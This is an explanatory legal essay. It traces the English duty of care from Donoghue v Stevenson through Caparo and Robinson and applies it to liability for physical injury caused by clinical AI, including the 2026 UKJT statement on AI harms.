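# The Caparo test and whether AI developers and deployers owe a duty of care in English law

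## The duty of care and what Caparo decided, 1932 to 1990

In English law, a person can claim compensation in negligence for harm caused by someone else's carelessness, even if the two had no contract. Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the usual remedy is money. Someone hurt by an AI system who never dealt with the company that built it has no contract to sue on, so they will often turn to negligence. A court will first consider whether the company owed them a duty of care. English judges developed their approach to that question in cases about ginger beer, bank references and company accounts.

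A claimant in negligence must prove four things. First, the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause that person that kind of harm. Second, the defendant breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Third, the breach caused the claimant loss. Fourth, the loss was not too remote, which roughly means that it was of a foreseeable kind. Without a duty, the claim fails however careless the defendant was. Whether a duty exists is a question of law, so a court can decide it before hearing any evidence by assuming that the claimant's allegations are true. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, did this in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) and *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), without deciding in either case whether the defendant had actually been careless.

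### The search for a general rule

On 26 August 1928 a friend bought Mary Donoghue a ginger beer in a café in Paisley. It came in a dark opaque glass bottle, and she had drunk some before her friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail floated out. She claimed £500 from the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for shock and illness. Her friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. Under the older cases, a manufacturer was liable only to people he had a contract with, unless the article was dangerous in itself or he knew of the danger. The House of Lords held by three to two that Stevenson could owe her a duty because he had meant the drink to reach the consumer in the same state as it left his factory, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine it on the way. The case was Scottish, but both sides agreed that English law was the same.

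Lord Atkin, in the majority, looked for what all the decided duties had in common. He said that you must take reasonable care to avoid acts that you can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure your neighbour. Your neighbours in law are the people "so closely and directly affected by my act" that you ought to have them in mind when you act. He called this closeness proximity and said that it went beyond physical nearness. He also warned that the more general a definition is, the more likely it is to leave out something essential. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, thought that the majority's reasoning set no limit on the duty. "If one step, why not fifty?" he asked, echoing a judge of 1842. He argued against recognising a duty owed by the maker of a bottle to whoever drank from it, because the builder of a house would then owe one to whoever sat under the ceiling.

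Donoghue v Stevenson concerned bodily injury. Courts had far more trouble with pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. They generally refused such claims. For example, a business that has only hired the use of a ship cannot recover its lost profits from whoever carelessly damages the ship. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), an advertising firm wanted to know whether a customer could meet a contract worth £8,000 to £9,000, so its bank asked the customer's bank. The customer's bank said yes, "without responsibility". The customer failed and the firm lost its money. The disclaimer defeated the claim, but the House of Lords held that a careless statement could in principle make its maker liable for pure economic loss even without a contract.

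They explained this by an assumption of responsibility, meaning that the defendant takes on a task or gives information for someone and so comes to owe them a duty. The phrase misleadingly suggests that the defendant chooses to owe the duty. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a building society and disclaimed all liability to the buyer. The Lords held that he owed her a duty anyway and that the disclaimer was ineffective under statute. Lord Griffiths remarked that the phrase could only refer to circumstances in which the law will "deem" the speaker to have assumed responsibility, which leaves open what those circumstances are.

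Lord Wilberforce tried to draw the cases together in Anns v Merton London Borough Council (1977), which concerned a council's inspection of building foundations. He said a court facing a new situation should decide whether a duty existed in two steps, and need not match the situation to an old one. The court should first ask whether the parties were close enough that the defendant could reasonably expect carelessness to harm the claimant. If so, a duty existed on the face of it. The court should then ask whether anything ought to cancel or narrow that duty, for example by limiting who could claim or for what.

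The first stage of the Anns test caused trouble because several judges took it to require only foreseeability, and a great deal of harm is foreseeable. In New Zealand, a majority in Scott Group v McFarlane (1978) held that a company's auditors owed a duty to a takeover bidder because they could foresee that a bidder would rely on the accounts. An English judge and a Scottish one soon reasoned the same way. On that reading, a claimant could easily establish a prima facie duty, and the defendant had to find a policy reason to escape it. In 1985, Justice Brennan of the High Court of Australia objected to "a massive extension of a prima facie duty of care" limited only by indefinable considerations. He wanted new categories of negligence to develop incrementally, by analogy with established ones. By then, Lord Wilberforce himself had rejected the reading of Anns that equated proximity with foreseeability.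 In a series of decisions from the mid-1980s, Lord Keith repeatedly held that foreseeability was not enough, and by 1988 he said that judges had made the point "almost too frequently to require repetition".

### The audit of Fidelity plc

Fidelity plc made and sold electrical equipment, and its shares traded on the London Stock Exchange. The Dickman family had founded it and still held almost 20 per cent, according to Mitchell's short article on the case, *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman and others (1990)*. In early March 1984 a press release warned that the year's profits would fall well short of £2.2 million. The share price fell from 143p on 1 March to 75p on 2 April and 63p by the start of June. Touche Ross, a firm of chartered accountants, audited the accounts for the year and certified that they gave a true and fair view of the company's position. The accounts, which Fidelity sent to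 its shareholders on 12 June, showed a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo later alleged that they overvalued stock and allowed too little for after-sales credits, and that the true result was a loss of more than £400,000.

Caparo had bought its first 100,000 shares on 8 June, four days before the accounts went out. It bought another 50,000 on 12 June and held 29.9 per cent by 6 July. In September it bid for the rest at 120p a share, then at 125p, and by 25 October it had 91.8 per cent and was about to buy out the remaining holders compulsorily. In July 1985 it sued two of the directors, Steven and Robert Dickman, for fraud, and Touche Ross for negligence. The Dickmans are named in the case title but took no part in the appeal, which concerned only the auditors.

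Caparo claimed that Touche Ross owed it a duty both as an investor in the market and as an existing shareholder. The trial judge, Sir Neil Lawson, rejected both claims. In the Court of Appeal (*Caparo Industries Plc. v. Dickman and Others*, 1988), Lords Justices Bingham and Taylor agreed with him about outside investors but held that auditors owed a duty to individual shareholders, including those who relied on the accounts to buy more shares. Lord Justice O'Connor dissented. Both sides appealed, and on 8 February 1990 the five judges of the House of Lords held unanimously that Touche Ross had owed Caparo no duty in either capacity.

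The House of Lords decided the case on the purpose of the audit. Shareholders in a large public company cannot run it themselves, so they leave management to directors and can call them to account only together, in general meeting. The Companies Act 1985 required an independent auditor to check the directors' figures and report to that meeting. Lord Oliver concluded that Parliament had made the audit compulsory to protect the company itself and to let its shareholders use their collective powers to reward, control or remove the directors. If a careless audit hid a director's theft, the company would suffer the loss and could sue the auditor. Parliament had not made the audit compulsory to help anyone trade in the shares, which is what Caparo had used the report for.

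This reading of the statute was open to argument. Lord Justice Bingham had found a wider commercial intention in it, to give people confidence in shares by letting them make informed investment decisions. Lord Oliver admitted that his own account did not explain why companies also had to send their accounts to preference shareholders who had no vote. He also accepted that if the purpose of the information had been to guide investment, it would not be hard to find a duty covering bad investments. The answer therefore depended heavily on what Parliament intended, which the Act did not expressly state.

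The Lords had a stronger argument against the Court of Appeal's position, which protected existing shareholders who bought more shares but not outside investors. O'Connor had imagined a shareholder who buys more shares on the strength of the accounts and shows them to a friend, who owns none and does the same. Both lose money by relying on the same figures, but only the shareholder could recover. Caparo itself could have recovered for shares it bought after it was first registered as a shareholder, but not for those it bought before, which was just as odd. Lord Bridge, who gave the leading speech, attributed the error to considering duty in the abstract. He said a court must always identify the kind of damage from which the defendant had to protect the claimant. An auditor might owe a shareholder some care for the value of shares already held, but buying more was a separate transaction, and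 for that purpose Caparo was just another member of the investing public.

### Three ingredients

Caparo is famous for a passage in Lord Bridge's speech in the House of Lords. He said recent decisions had shown that any duty of care has three requirements: the damage must be foreseeable, the parties must be in a relationship of "proximity" or "neighbourhood", and the court must consider it "fair, just and reasonable" to impose a duty of a given scope on one party for the benefit of the other.

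Caparo had no difficulty with foreseeability. The Lords assumed that Touche Ross knew, or ought to have known, that Fidelity was vulnerable to a takeover and that a bidder might well rely on the accounts. During the hearing, Caparo asked to change "might well" to "highly probable". Lord Bridge was content to assume that too, but it did not change the outcome.

The claim failed on proximity. Lord Bridge identified what the earlier cases imposing a duty for careless statements had in common. In each, the speaker knew what transaction the claimant was considering, knew that the statement would reach the claimant, and knew that the claimant would very probably rely on it in deciding whether to go ahead. The surveyor in Smith v Eric S Bush fits this description closely. He was valuing one house for one purchase, and knew that the buyer had paid for the valuation and would probably rely on it.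 Touche Ross, by contrast, had certified accounts that any member of the public could read and use in any dealing with the company.

The House of Lords did not discuss fairness separately. Its reasons of that kind appear in the discussion of proximity, and the main one is a fear that Chief Judge Cardozo of New York had expressed in 1931: "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A bad bottle of ginger beer injures one drinker, but a statement (including an answer from an AI chatbot) can pass between readers indefinitely and each may use it differently, so its maker cannot tell how much is at stake. Lord Oliver foresaw "a limitless vista of uninsurable risk" for professionals. Lord Bridge had a further objection that had less to do with the amount of liability. He said a duty to everyone would entitle the world at large to appropriate the auditor's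 expertise.

Caparo's counsel, Christopher Bathurst, replied that few companies would bid in reliance on any one set of accounts. He argued that each could claim only the amount by which the shares fell when the true position became known, and that nobody could claim once the accounts were out of date. If auditors still faced ruinous liability, Parliament could limit it. He added that, without a duty, over-optimistic accounts would normally give rise to no liability.

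This is a fair description of bidders, and the Lords did not really dispute it, but they asked why the duty should stop at bidders. Lord Oliver could see no logical difference between someone buying a whole company and someone buying a few shares, who is if anything less likely to make independent enquiries. Lord Bridge thought the duty would then extend to lenders and to suppliers giving credit. They worried that the duty would have no clear limit, much as Lord Buckmaster had worried in 1932, and Lord Bridge said that only Parliament could create a duty so wide.

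### Labels and analogies

Textbooks turned Lord Bridge's three ingredients into "the Caparo test". Lord Griffiths had already used the same three in Smith v Eric S Bush the year before, and counsel for Touche Ross opened his argument in Caparo with them. In the next sentence of his speech to the House of Lords, Lord Bridge said that proximity and fairness were too imprecise to serve as practical tests and amounted to "little more than convenient labels" for the features of situations in which the law recognises a duty. He thought that the law had moved back towards distinct categories of case, and he adopted Justice Brennan's view that new categories should develop incrementally and by analogy. Lord Roskill denied that there was any "simple formula or touchstone". Lord Oliver suspected that the three requirements were usually "merely facets of the same thing" and compared the search for a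 general test to chasing a will-o'-the-wisp. Using the three parts as a checklist therefore goes against Lord Bridge's own advice, as the Supreme Court pointed out in Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire in 2018.

Courts reasoning by analogy must also choose which features of the earlier cases matter. Lord Justice Bingham had stressed the closeness between auditors and shareholders: the shareholders vote to appoint the auditor, the fee comes from money that might otherwise have gone to them as dividends, and each of them receives the report. The Lords looked at the same relationship but gave more weight to the purpose of the report, and neither choice follows from the word "proximity".

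Caparo concerned money lost through reliance on a document, and the judges said that bodily injury was different. Lord Bridge called the distinction between physical harm and purely economic loss one of the most important in this part of the law. Lord Oliver explained that where damage is physical and direct, its foreseeability can itself establish proximity. Borrowing an example from Lord Justice Bingham, he said it is enough that the claimant happens to be the person who bought the offending ginger beer. He thought this could hold even where the harm came through words. His examples were a chemist's assistant who mislabels a dangerous medicine, a doctor who gives careless advice over the telephone about a sick child, and an architect who tells a bricklayer to take the keystone out of an arch.

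## How the three-part test spread and was then confined, 1990 to 2026

Lord Bridge had warned that his three ingredients would not work as a practical test, but lawyers soon used them as one in claims of every kind. This mattered most to people who had suffered physical harm. Since 1932 they had rarely needed to show much more than that the harm was foreseeable. If all three parts applied to every claim, a defendant who had foreseeably hurt someone could still argue that liability would be unfair.

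### The sinking of the Nicholas H

The House of Lords accepted that argument in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995). In February 1986 the bulk carrier Nicholas H was carrying lead and zinc concentrate from South America to Europe when her hull cracked. She anchored off San Juan, Puerto Rico, where more cracks opened. The US Coast Guard persuaded her owners to call in their classification society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK). Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they meet certain standards, and a ship without a certificate is in practice too expensive to insure. On 25 February NKK's surveyor recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owners objected because this would have meant unloading the cargo. On 2 March, after some temporary welding, the surveyor passed the ship as fit to finish her voyage, and she sailed the same day. The welds cracked on 3 March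 and she sank on 9 March, without loss of life.

The cargo was worth more than $6 million. Legislation capped the shipowners' liability according to the ship's tonnage, so the cargo owners settled with them for about $500,000 and sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million or so. The courts decided the question of duty on the assumption that Ducat's carelessness had sunk the ship and caused foreseeable physical damage to the cargo. The trial judge found a duty, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Lords upheld the Court of Appeal by four to one.

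The cargo owners argued first that foreseeability was enough where the damage was physical, relying on Lord Oliver in Caparo. Lord Steyn, for the majority, replied that proximity and fairness were relevant to all cases "whatever the nature of the harm". He accepted that a duty of care is usually obvious when someone directly injures a person or damages their goods. If Ducat had dropped a lighted cigarette into a combustible cargo, the claim might have been strong. But Ducat had only given advice about a ship, and her owners were primarily responsible for keeping her seaworthy.

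Lord Steyn was willing to assume proximity, so the claim depended on whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. His main reason for refusing one was that it would upset the bargain between shipowners and cargo owners. An international code called the Hague Rules, together with the tonnage cap, limited what a shipowner had to pay for lost cargo, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. If cargo owners could recover the rest from classification societies, he expected the societies to pass the cost back to the shipowners, who would lose the benefit of the limit. He also gave weight to NKK's being a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea. It carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, and he feared that the threat of claims would make it act defensively, or make it unwilling to inspect the ships that most needed it.

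Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought the case was a straightforward application of Donoghue v Stevenson. The Hague Rules did not deal with the liability of outsiders. They applied here only because of the type of contract under which the cargo travelled, and he thought it would make nonsense of the law if the surveyor's duty depended on that. Ship repairers already owed cargo owners a duty, with no cap on their liability. If a surveyor carelessly told a repairer's fitter that four bolts would hold a cover that needed six, Lord Lloyd could see no principle that would excuse the surveyor when a fitter who made the same mistake on his own would be liable. He added that hospitals are also charitable and still have to take care, and that the court had no evidence about the cost of insurance.

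Lord Lloyd was surely right about the evidence. Lord Steyn's views on who would end up paying were plausible, but they were only predictions. He came closest to answering the comparison with repairers when he said that the surveyor's role was subsidiary, but that does not answer the point about the bolts. The cap on shipowners' liability was a better reason, though it is specific to shipping. Lord Lloyd also thought it almost self-evident that Ducat owed a duty to the crew, whose lives depended on his decision.

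The Court of Appeal soon faced much the same question about an injured person in *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1998). Collins had bought and assembled a kit aircraft. An inspector approved the work and certified the aircraft as airworthy, and a flying association issued a certificate of fitness for flight. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and the aircraft crashed and injured Perrett, a passenger. The inspector and the association relied on *Marc Rich*. The court held that both owed Perrett a duty.

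Lord Justice Hobhouse thought the defendants' argument tried to extend limits designed for economic loss to personal injury. Earlier judges had already decided that it was fair for people in Perrett's position to recover, he said, and "the law cannot be re-made for every case". He therefore read Marc Rich as adding nothing to what an injured person had to prove, unless they were trying to establish a new principle of liability. This is hard to reconcile with Lord Steyn's view that all three parts were relevant to every claim, which would always allow a court to reopen the question of fairness.

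### An arrest in Huddersfield

The UK Supreme Court's *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018) settled the disagreement largely in Hobhouse's favour. In July 2008 Detective Sergeant Willan saw a young man named Williams apparently dealing drugs in a Huddersfield park. He expected Williams to run, so he called for help and followed him to a bookmaker's on a shopping street. Four plain-clothes officers took up positions on either side of the shop. Elizabeth Robinson, who was 76 and relatively frail, was walking past within a yard of Williams when Willan and a colleague seized him. Williams struggled and backed into her, and all three men fell on top of her.

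The trial judge found that the officers had been negligent. Willan accepted that he would have walked past Williams if he had seen anyone in harm's way, but he had not noticed Robinson, who was right in front of him. The judge still dismissed her claim because he thought Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire (1988) made the police immune. In Hill, the House of Lords had rejected a claim that the police carelessly failed to catch a murderer before he killed again, partly because fear of being sued might make officers defensive and divert them from fighting crime.

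Robinson lost again in the Court of Appeal. Lady Justice Hallett said that the Caparo test "applies to all claims in the modern law of negligence" and that most claims about how the police investigate crime or arrest suspects would fail its third part. She found no proximity between Robinson and the officers, although they had landed on her. She held that Williams had caused the injury and the police had merely failed to prevent it.

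The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. Lord Reed, with whom Lady Hale and Lord Hodge agreed, began by saying that reading Caparo as laying down one test for every claim missed the point of the case, which was to reject the idea of such a test. He found it ironic that lawyers had made one out of the words just before Lord Bridge's warning.

He then explained that a court should look first at what earlier courts have decided. They have held, for example, that drivers owe a duty to other road users, manufacturers to consumers, employers to employees and doctors to patients, but that auditors owe none to people thinking of investing in the company. Where precedent gives an answer, the court follows it and does not ask again whether the duty is fair, because fairness was part of the reason for the rule. If judges reopened that question whenever the merits of a case seemed to justify it,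 the law would become inconsistent and unpredictable. The Supreme Court can still be asked to depart from a line of cases.

A case is novel only when established principles give no answer. The court then looks for the closest analogies by working out which features of earlier cases were legally significant, and tries to keep the law coherent. It also weighs the reasons for and against liability to decide whether a duty would be just and reasonable. The third part of the Caparo test still applies in novel cases, as one consideration in developing the law by small steps.

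Robinson's case was not novel. The officers' actions foreseeably endangered the pedestrians next to Williams, and foreseeability was enough to establish a duty of care for personal injury caused in this way. Williams's decision to struggle did not excuse them, because that was the danger they had to guard against. Lord Reed said the standard of care would protect officers who made reasonable decisions under pressure, so there was no need to deny the duty.

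Lord Reed had to explain away Marc Rich, which he described as a case about negligent advice whose reasoning was essentially directed to economic loss. That reading is difficult because the Lords had assumed that the cargo owners suffered physical damage and had rejected the argument that this made proximity and fairness irrelevant, in a passage that Lord Mance quoted at length. The UK Supreme Court did not overrule Marc Rich, so the case remains an obstacle for someone whose property is damaged after a careless inspection, though much less of one for someone who is injured.

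### Where established law ends

Later in 2018 the Supreme Court decided two cases that show how much depends on whether a court treats a duty as novel. In Darnley v Croydon Health Services, a man with a head injury went to an emergency department, where the receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours, though a nurse would have seen him within half an hour. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The Court of Appeal had worried about creating a new duty for receptionists and about the burden on hospitals. The Supreme Court held that hospitals already owed patients a duty not to cause them physical injury, and that this duty covered misleading information about waiting times, so the court did not need to ask whether a duty would be fair.

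In James-Bowen v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis, police officers complained that their chief had settled a lawsuit about their conduct without protecting their reputations. No earlier case had decided whether an employer defending a claim owed its employees a duty to protect their reputations. The court looked at the closest analogies, weighed the conflict of interest that the duty would create for the employer, and refused to recognise it.

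The court could have described Darnley as a new kind of claim too, since no reported case had held a hospital liable for what a receptionist said about waiting times. Instead, it described the case more broadly, in terms of hospitals and patients. Claimants therefore have good reason to describe their case broadly enough to fit an existing duty, and defendants to stress any feature that no court has considered. Lord Reed's requirement to identify the legally significant features does not settle how general the description should be.

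### Harm done by somebody else

Robinson won partly because the police had acted. Courts are much less willing to impose a duty when the defendant only failed to protect the claimant from someone else. Lord Reed said that negligence law generally imposes duties not to cause harm, rather than duties to provide benefits, and he counted protection from other people as a benefit. For example, a person who watches a stranger's child drown in a shallow pool and does nothing owes the child no duty.

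In Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police (2015), Joanna Michael had called 999 and said that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. The call reached a neighbouring force, which graded it as needing an immediate response but passed on an abbreviated account, and South Wales Police gave it a lower priority. He stabbed her to death before officers arrived. The Supreme Court held by five to two, with Lady Hale and Lord Kerr dissenting, that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence. The majority found that the call handler had not assumed responsibility for Michael, because the handler had only promised to pass the call on. Her family could continue a separate claim under the Human Rights Act.

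This rule covers dangers that the defendant did not create. Even then there are exceptions, and Lord Reed took his list from a 2016 article by the legal scholars Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. A duty can arise if the defendant:

- has assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant from the danger;
- has done something that stops another person from protecting them;
- has a special level of control over the source of the danger;
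- has a status that brings an obligation to protect, as a parent has.

A defendant who creates the danger, by contrast, may have to guard against what other people will do with it. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), officers in charge of young offenders on an island carelessly let them escape, and the boys damaged a yacht. Lord Reid said that the officers would be liable for their own carelessness rather than for the boys' wrongdoing as such, because they knew that their carelessness would probably lead to this kind of damage.

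In Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (2024), the Supreme Court considered the liability of a rescuer who arrives and then leaves. A driver named Kendall skidded on black ice one morning in March 2014, called the police and tried to warn other motorists. Officers arrived, put up a warning sign and cleared debris. Kendall left in an ambulance. The officers then removed their sign and left the ice untreated. Soon afterwards another car skidded into Malcolm Tindall's, and both drivers died. Tindall's widow argued that the police had made matters worse, because Kendall would otherwise have kept warning people.

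The court accepted that someone who deters another rescuer can owe a duty to provide the missing help. But the defendant must at least have had reason to know they were having this effect, and the widow had not alleged facts showing that the officers did. The officers put up the sign and then removed it, which left the road as dangerous as they had found it. The court therefore compared the claimant's position with what it would have been if the defendant had never become involved. This comparison is more useful than asking whether the defendant "acted", since the officers in Tindall did several things.

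### Has policy gone, or only moved?

Lords Mance and Hughes agreed that Robinson should win and that courts need not go through the three parts in every claim. They disagreed with Lord Reed about the role of policy in the established categories. Lord Mance thought it unrealistic to suggest that judges create and extend them without making policy choices. He gave examples of claimants who had lost even though the authorities had harmed them by positive acts. One was Duwayne Brooks, a witness to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, who alleged that police mistreatment had worsened his post-traumatic stress. Lord Mance thought that holding the police liable to bystanders in Robinson was itself a policy choice, which the court should make openly.

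Lord Hughes went further, saying that the great majority of cases can be described either as acts or as omissions. Michael's family could point to an act, the inaccurate message between the two forces. Courts readily find that teachers, doctors and employers have assumed responsibility for people, and they could have found that the police had too. In his view, they did not do so for a policy reason: they believed that such a duty would do the public more harm than good.

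Lord Reed replied that the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it is inherent in negligence and much older than the policy arguments about policing, and that redescribing the conduct does not remove it. If a driver travelling at 50 miles an hour fails to brake and hits another car, as a matter of common sense he caused the crash by driving into it. Lord Reed said that Hill relied on policy because it was decided while Anns stood, when judges who wanted to reject such a claim had to find a policy reason. Once the courts had abandoned Anns, they could reject such claims under the ordinary rule about omissions.

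Academic lawyers were arguing about this well before 2018. Robert Stevens, in *Torts and Rights* (2007), objected to judges deciding negligence cases on policy at all, arguing that they lack the expertise to predict social consequences and the democratic authority to choose between them. The decision in *Marc Rich* gives some support to his point about expertise. Donal Nolan, in *Deconstructing the Duty of Care* (2013), argued that a better test for duty would not solve the problem, because "duty" combines separate questions, such as what kinds of damage the law protects against and when people must help others, and courts would do better to answer each directly.

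Others would keep a single test. Singapore's Court of Appeal adopted one in Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science and Technology Agency (2007). For every kind of damage, the court considers whether harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were proximate and whether policy points against a duty. Judges must therefore state their policy reasons openly, and nobody has to argue first about whether a case is novel. Lord Reed would answer that a single test also invites defendants to reargue settled duties. In practice the two approaches differ less than they appear to, because Singapore's judges also apply their test incrementally, by reference to decided cases.

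Lord Reed has the better argument about the method Caparo laid down. Foreseeability, proximity and fairness can all be present in every duty without a court having to check for them each time, as Hobhouse explained in Perrett. That answers the critics' strongest point, which is that Lord Bridge called the three "necessary ingredients in any situation" where a duty exists. The critics have a stronger case about policy. Lord Reed accepted that judges must consider the consequences of their decision in a novel case, and judges have some freedom in deciding which cases are novel. He treated Smith v Ministry of Defence (2013), about soldiers killed and injured on active duty, as novel because it concerned military equipment and combat. Lord Mance pointed out that it was also a case about negligence causing physical harm, and asked why it did not fall within that established category.

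## Physical injury caused by AI: who owes the duty

Suppose an NHS hospital uses AI software to check chest scans. The software marks one scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original image, and by then the cancer has spread. The patient considers suing the NHS trust that runs the hospital, the company that made the software, and the company that trained the AI model inside it. An NHS patient has no contract with any of them, so each claim in negligence depends on a duty of care.

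These defendants belong to an AI supply chain. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists six roles in the chain, taken from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. In the patient's case, a foundation model developer trained a general-purpose model and an application developer turned it into a tool for reading scans. The trust is the deployer and the patient is the affected third party. Some medical toolmakers train their own models and so fill both developer roles.

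Since *Robinson*, a court considers the fairness of a duty only if the case is novel, so the patient will want to argue that an AI injury is an established kind of case in new circumstances. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of senior lawyers who published a statement on AI liability in 2026, mostly takes that view. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, the group's draft treated truly novel cases as rare and applied well-established principles to many AI harms. That is plainly right for the radiologist, who owes the patient a duty with or without software, but less obvious for the company that made the tool. The patient will call the company a manufacturer, and manufacturers have owed consumers a duty since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932. The company will reply that it sells opinions to doctors rather than making physical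 goods.

### Fairness to doctors and fairness to patients

Smith and Fotheringham (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argued that software companies, as well as clinicians, should owe patients a duty of care. They considered a patient injured after a clinician followed an AI system's recommendation, and expected the clinician to be liable for letting the system's errors reach the patient. The software company might escape liability because the clinician was the one using the system, or because the clinician's decision counted as a new intervening act, which breaks the causal link between the company's carelessness and the injury. Smith and Fotheringham doubted that this was "fair, just and reasonable" to clinicians.

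Smith later explained the reasoning in a position paper. Companies choose to build clinical AI, and a company that designs a system to influence treatment can foresee that it will affect patients. The company also decides how to present the system. Smith quotes an IBM consultant who said that Watson, the company's cancer-treatment adviser, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do" and only makes recommendations. A company can thus get doctors to use its product while implying that the doctors are responsible. Smith feared that doctors would become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame when a system fails.

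Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) made a similar complaint in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A doctor can usually only accept the software's recommendation or use their own judgement, and may not know, for example, that a diabetes system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Lawton and colleagues thought patients would sue doctors anyway, because such claims need less evidence and the doctor's employer can afford to pay.

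The doctor rarely pays damages personally. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, says its indemnity schemes cover clinicians who use AI, subject to the schemes' usual terms. But when a trust pays for an employee's negligence, the employee has still been found at fault, and Lawton and colleagues describe the depression and anxiety that doctors involved in such incidents can suffer.

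Unfairness to doctors has a weakness as an argument about duty. Lord Bridge asked whether it is fair to impose a duty on one party for the benefit of the other, which here means on the toolmaker for the benefit of the patient. If the trust compensates the patient in full, the doctor's complaint is about how the defendants share the blame. That complaint becomes relevant through the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a defendant who has to pay recover a share from anyone else liable to the claimant for the same damage. In negligence, the toolmaker is liable to the patient only if it owed the patient a duty. If it owed none, the trust may have to rely on its contract with the toolmaker.

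Fairness to patients is a better reason for developers and suppliers to owe a duty. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) raises the case of a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI system that was wrong. Because the clinician took proper care, a claim based on the clinician's negligence fails, and the patient may have to claim against whoever developed or supplied the system.

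Smith and Fotheringham also proposed compensating patients before a court decides who is responsible, through what they called risk pooling. Everyone involved in designing, supplying and using a particular AI system would pay into an insurance scheme before the system was used. An injured patient would claim from the pool and receive money quickly, and a court could work out afterwards how much each contributor was responsible for. Contributions could change as judges decided more cases. Smith preferred a separate pool for each system because it would be simpler and more transparent, and thought that the cost would encourage companies to make their systems safer. However, a small pool spreads the risk less widely, so one serious fault could exhaust it.

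Four years later, in *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) still thought that clinicians would probably bear sole liability in negligence for software defects. They called for detailed professional guidance and for law reform that would consider risk pooling.

### Why the patient needs negligence

A person injured by a defective product can often claim more easily under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 than in negligence. The Act makes a producer liable for death, personal injury or damage to private property caused by a defective product, even if the producer took care. However, the Act predates modern software, and lawyers generally read "product" as something tangible. Clyde & Co think that radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify, but that a chatbot consulted by a clinician probably would not. A patient's rights under the Act could therefore depend on whether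 the hospital bought the AI as part of a scanner or subscribed to it online.

A patient who gets past that obstacle still faces others. Lawton and colleagues point out that, under the Act, the product must have been defective when the producer supplied it, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. Producers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

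*AI and the Law*, a July 2025 discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, uses the term "liability gaps" for cases in which an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable. The missed tumour could be such a case if the 1987 Act does not cover the software, the radiologist acted reasonably and the toolmaker owed no duty. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Commission announced on 31 July 2025 that it intended to review how the Act treats pure software. In July 2026 Clyde & Co expected a public consultation later that year and thought any change might take some time after that.

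### The UKJT statement and its authority

The UKJT is an industry-led body supported by the Ministry of Justice. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. The UKJT set up a subcommittee on AI liability in December 2024, consulted on a draft in January and February 2026, and published the final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July. Six barristers wrote it: Matthew Lavy, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. LawtechUK, the initiative that includes the UKJT, also names eight experts they consulted.

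The statement does not bind any court, but it may still have considerable influence because English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes. The UKJT concluded that English law can deal with AI harms through existing principles, but its job is to promote the use of English law, so it was unlikely to conclude the opposite.

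The drafters define AI broadly, as "a technology that is autonomous", and consider only unintended harm. They exclude issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, but discuss an NHS trust's liability to its patients, which is the basis of the patient's first claim.

### Suing the NHS trust

Hospitals owe their patients an established duty of care, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Darnley. If the radiologist was careless in agreeing with the software, the trust is vicariously liable, meaning legally responsible for its employee's wrong. The trust may also have been careless itself, for example by buying unsuitable software or failing to train its staff. Because the duty is established, a court would not go through the three Caparo ingredients, although all are present: a missed tumour foreseeably harms the patient, the hospital has accepted the patient into its care, and judges decided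 long ago that the duty is fair.

The patient must then show that someone fell below the required standard. Broadly, a professional meets that standard if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same and their view stands up to logical analysis. A radiologist who followed accepted practice in using the software may well meet it. The UKJT suggested that a radiologist could also be negligent for not using a system that is effective at finding tumours. Doctors may therefore come under pressure to use software whose workings they cannot check.

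If the radiologist and the trust both acted reasonably, the UKJT proposes that the patient rely on a non-delegable duty. Someone who owes such a duty must ensure that care is taken, and remains liable even after giving the work to a competent outsider. Examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the drafters added this analysis after the consultation.

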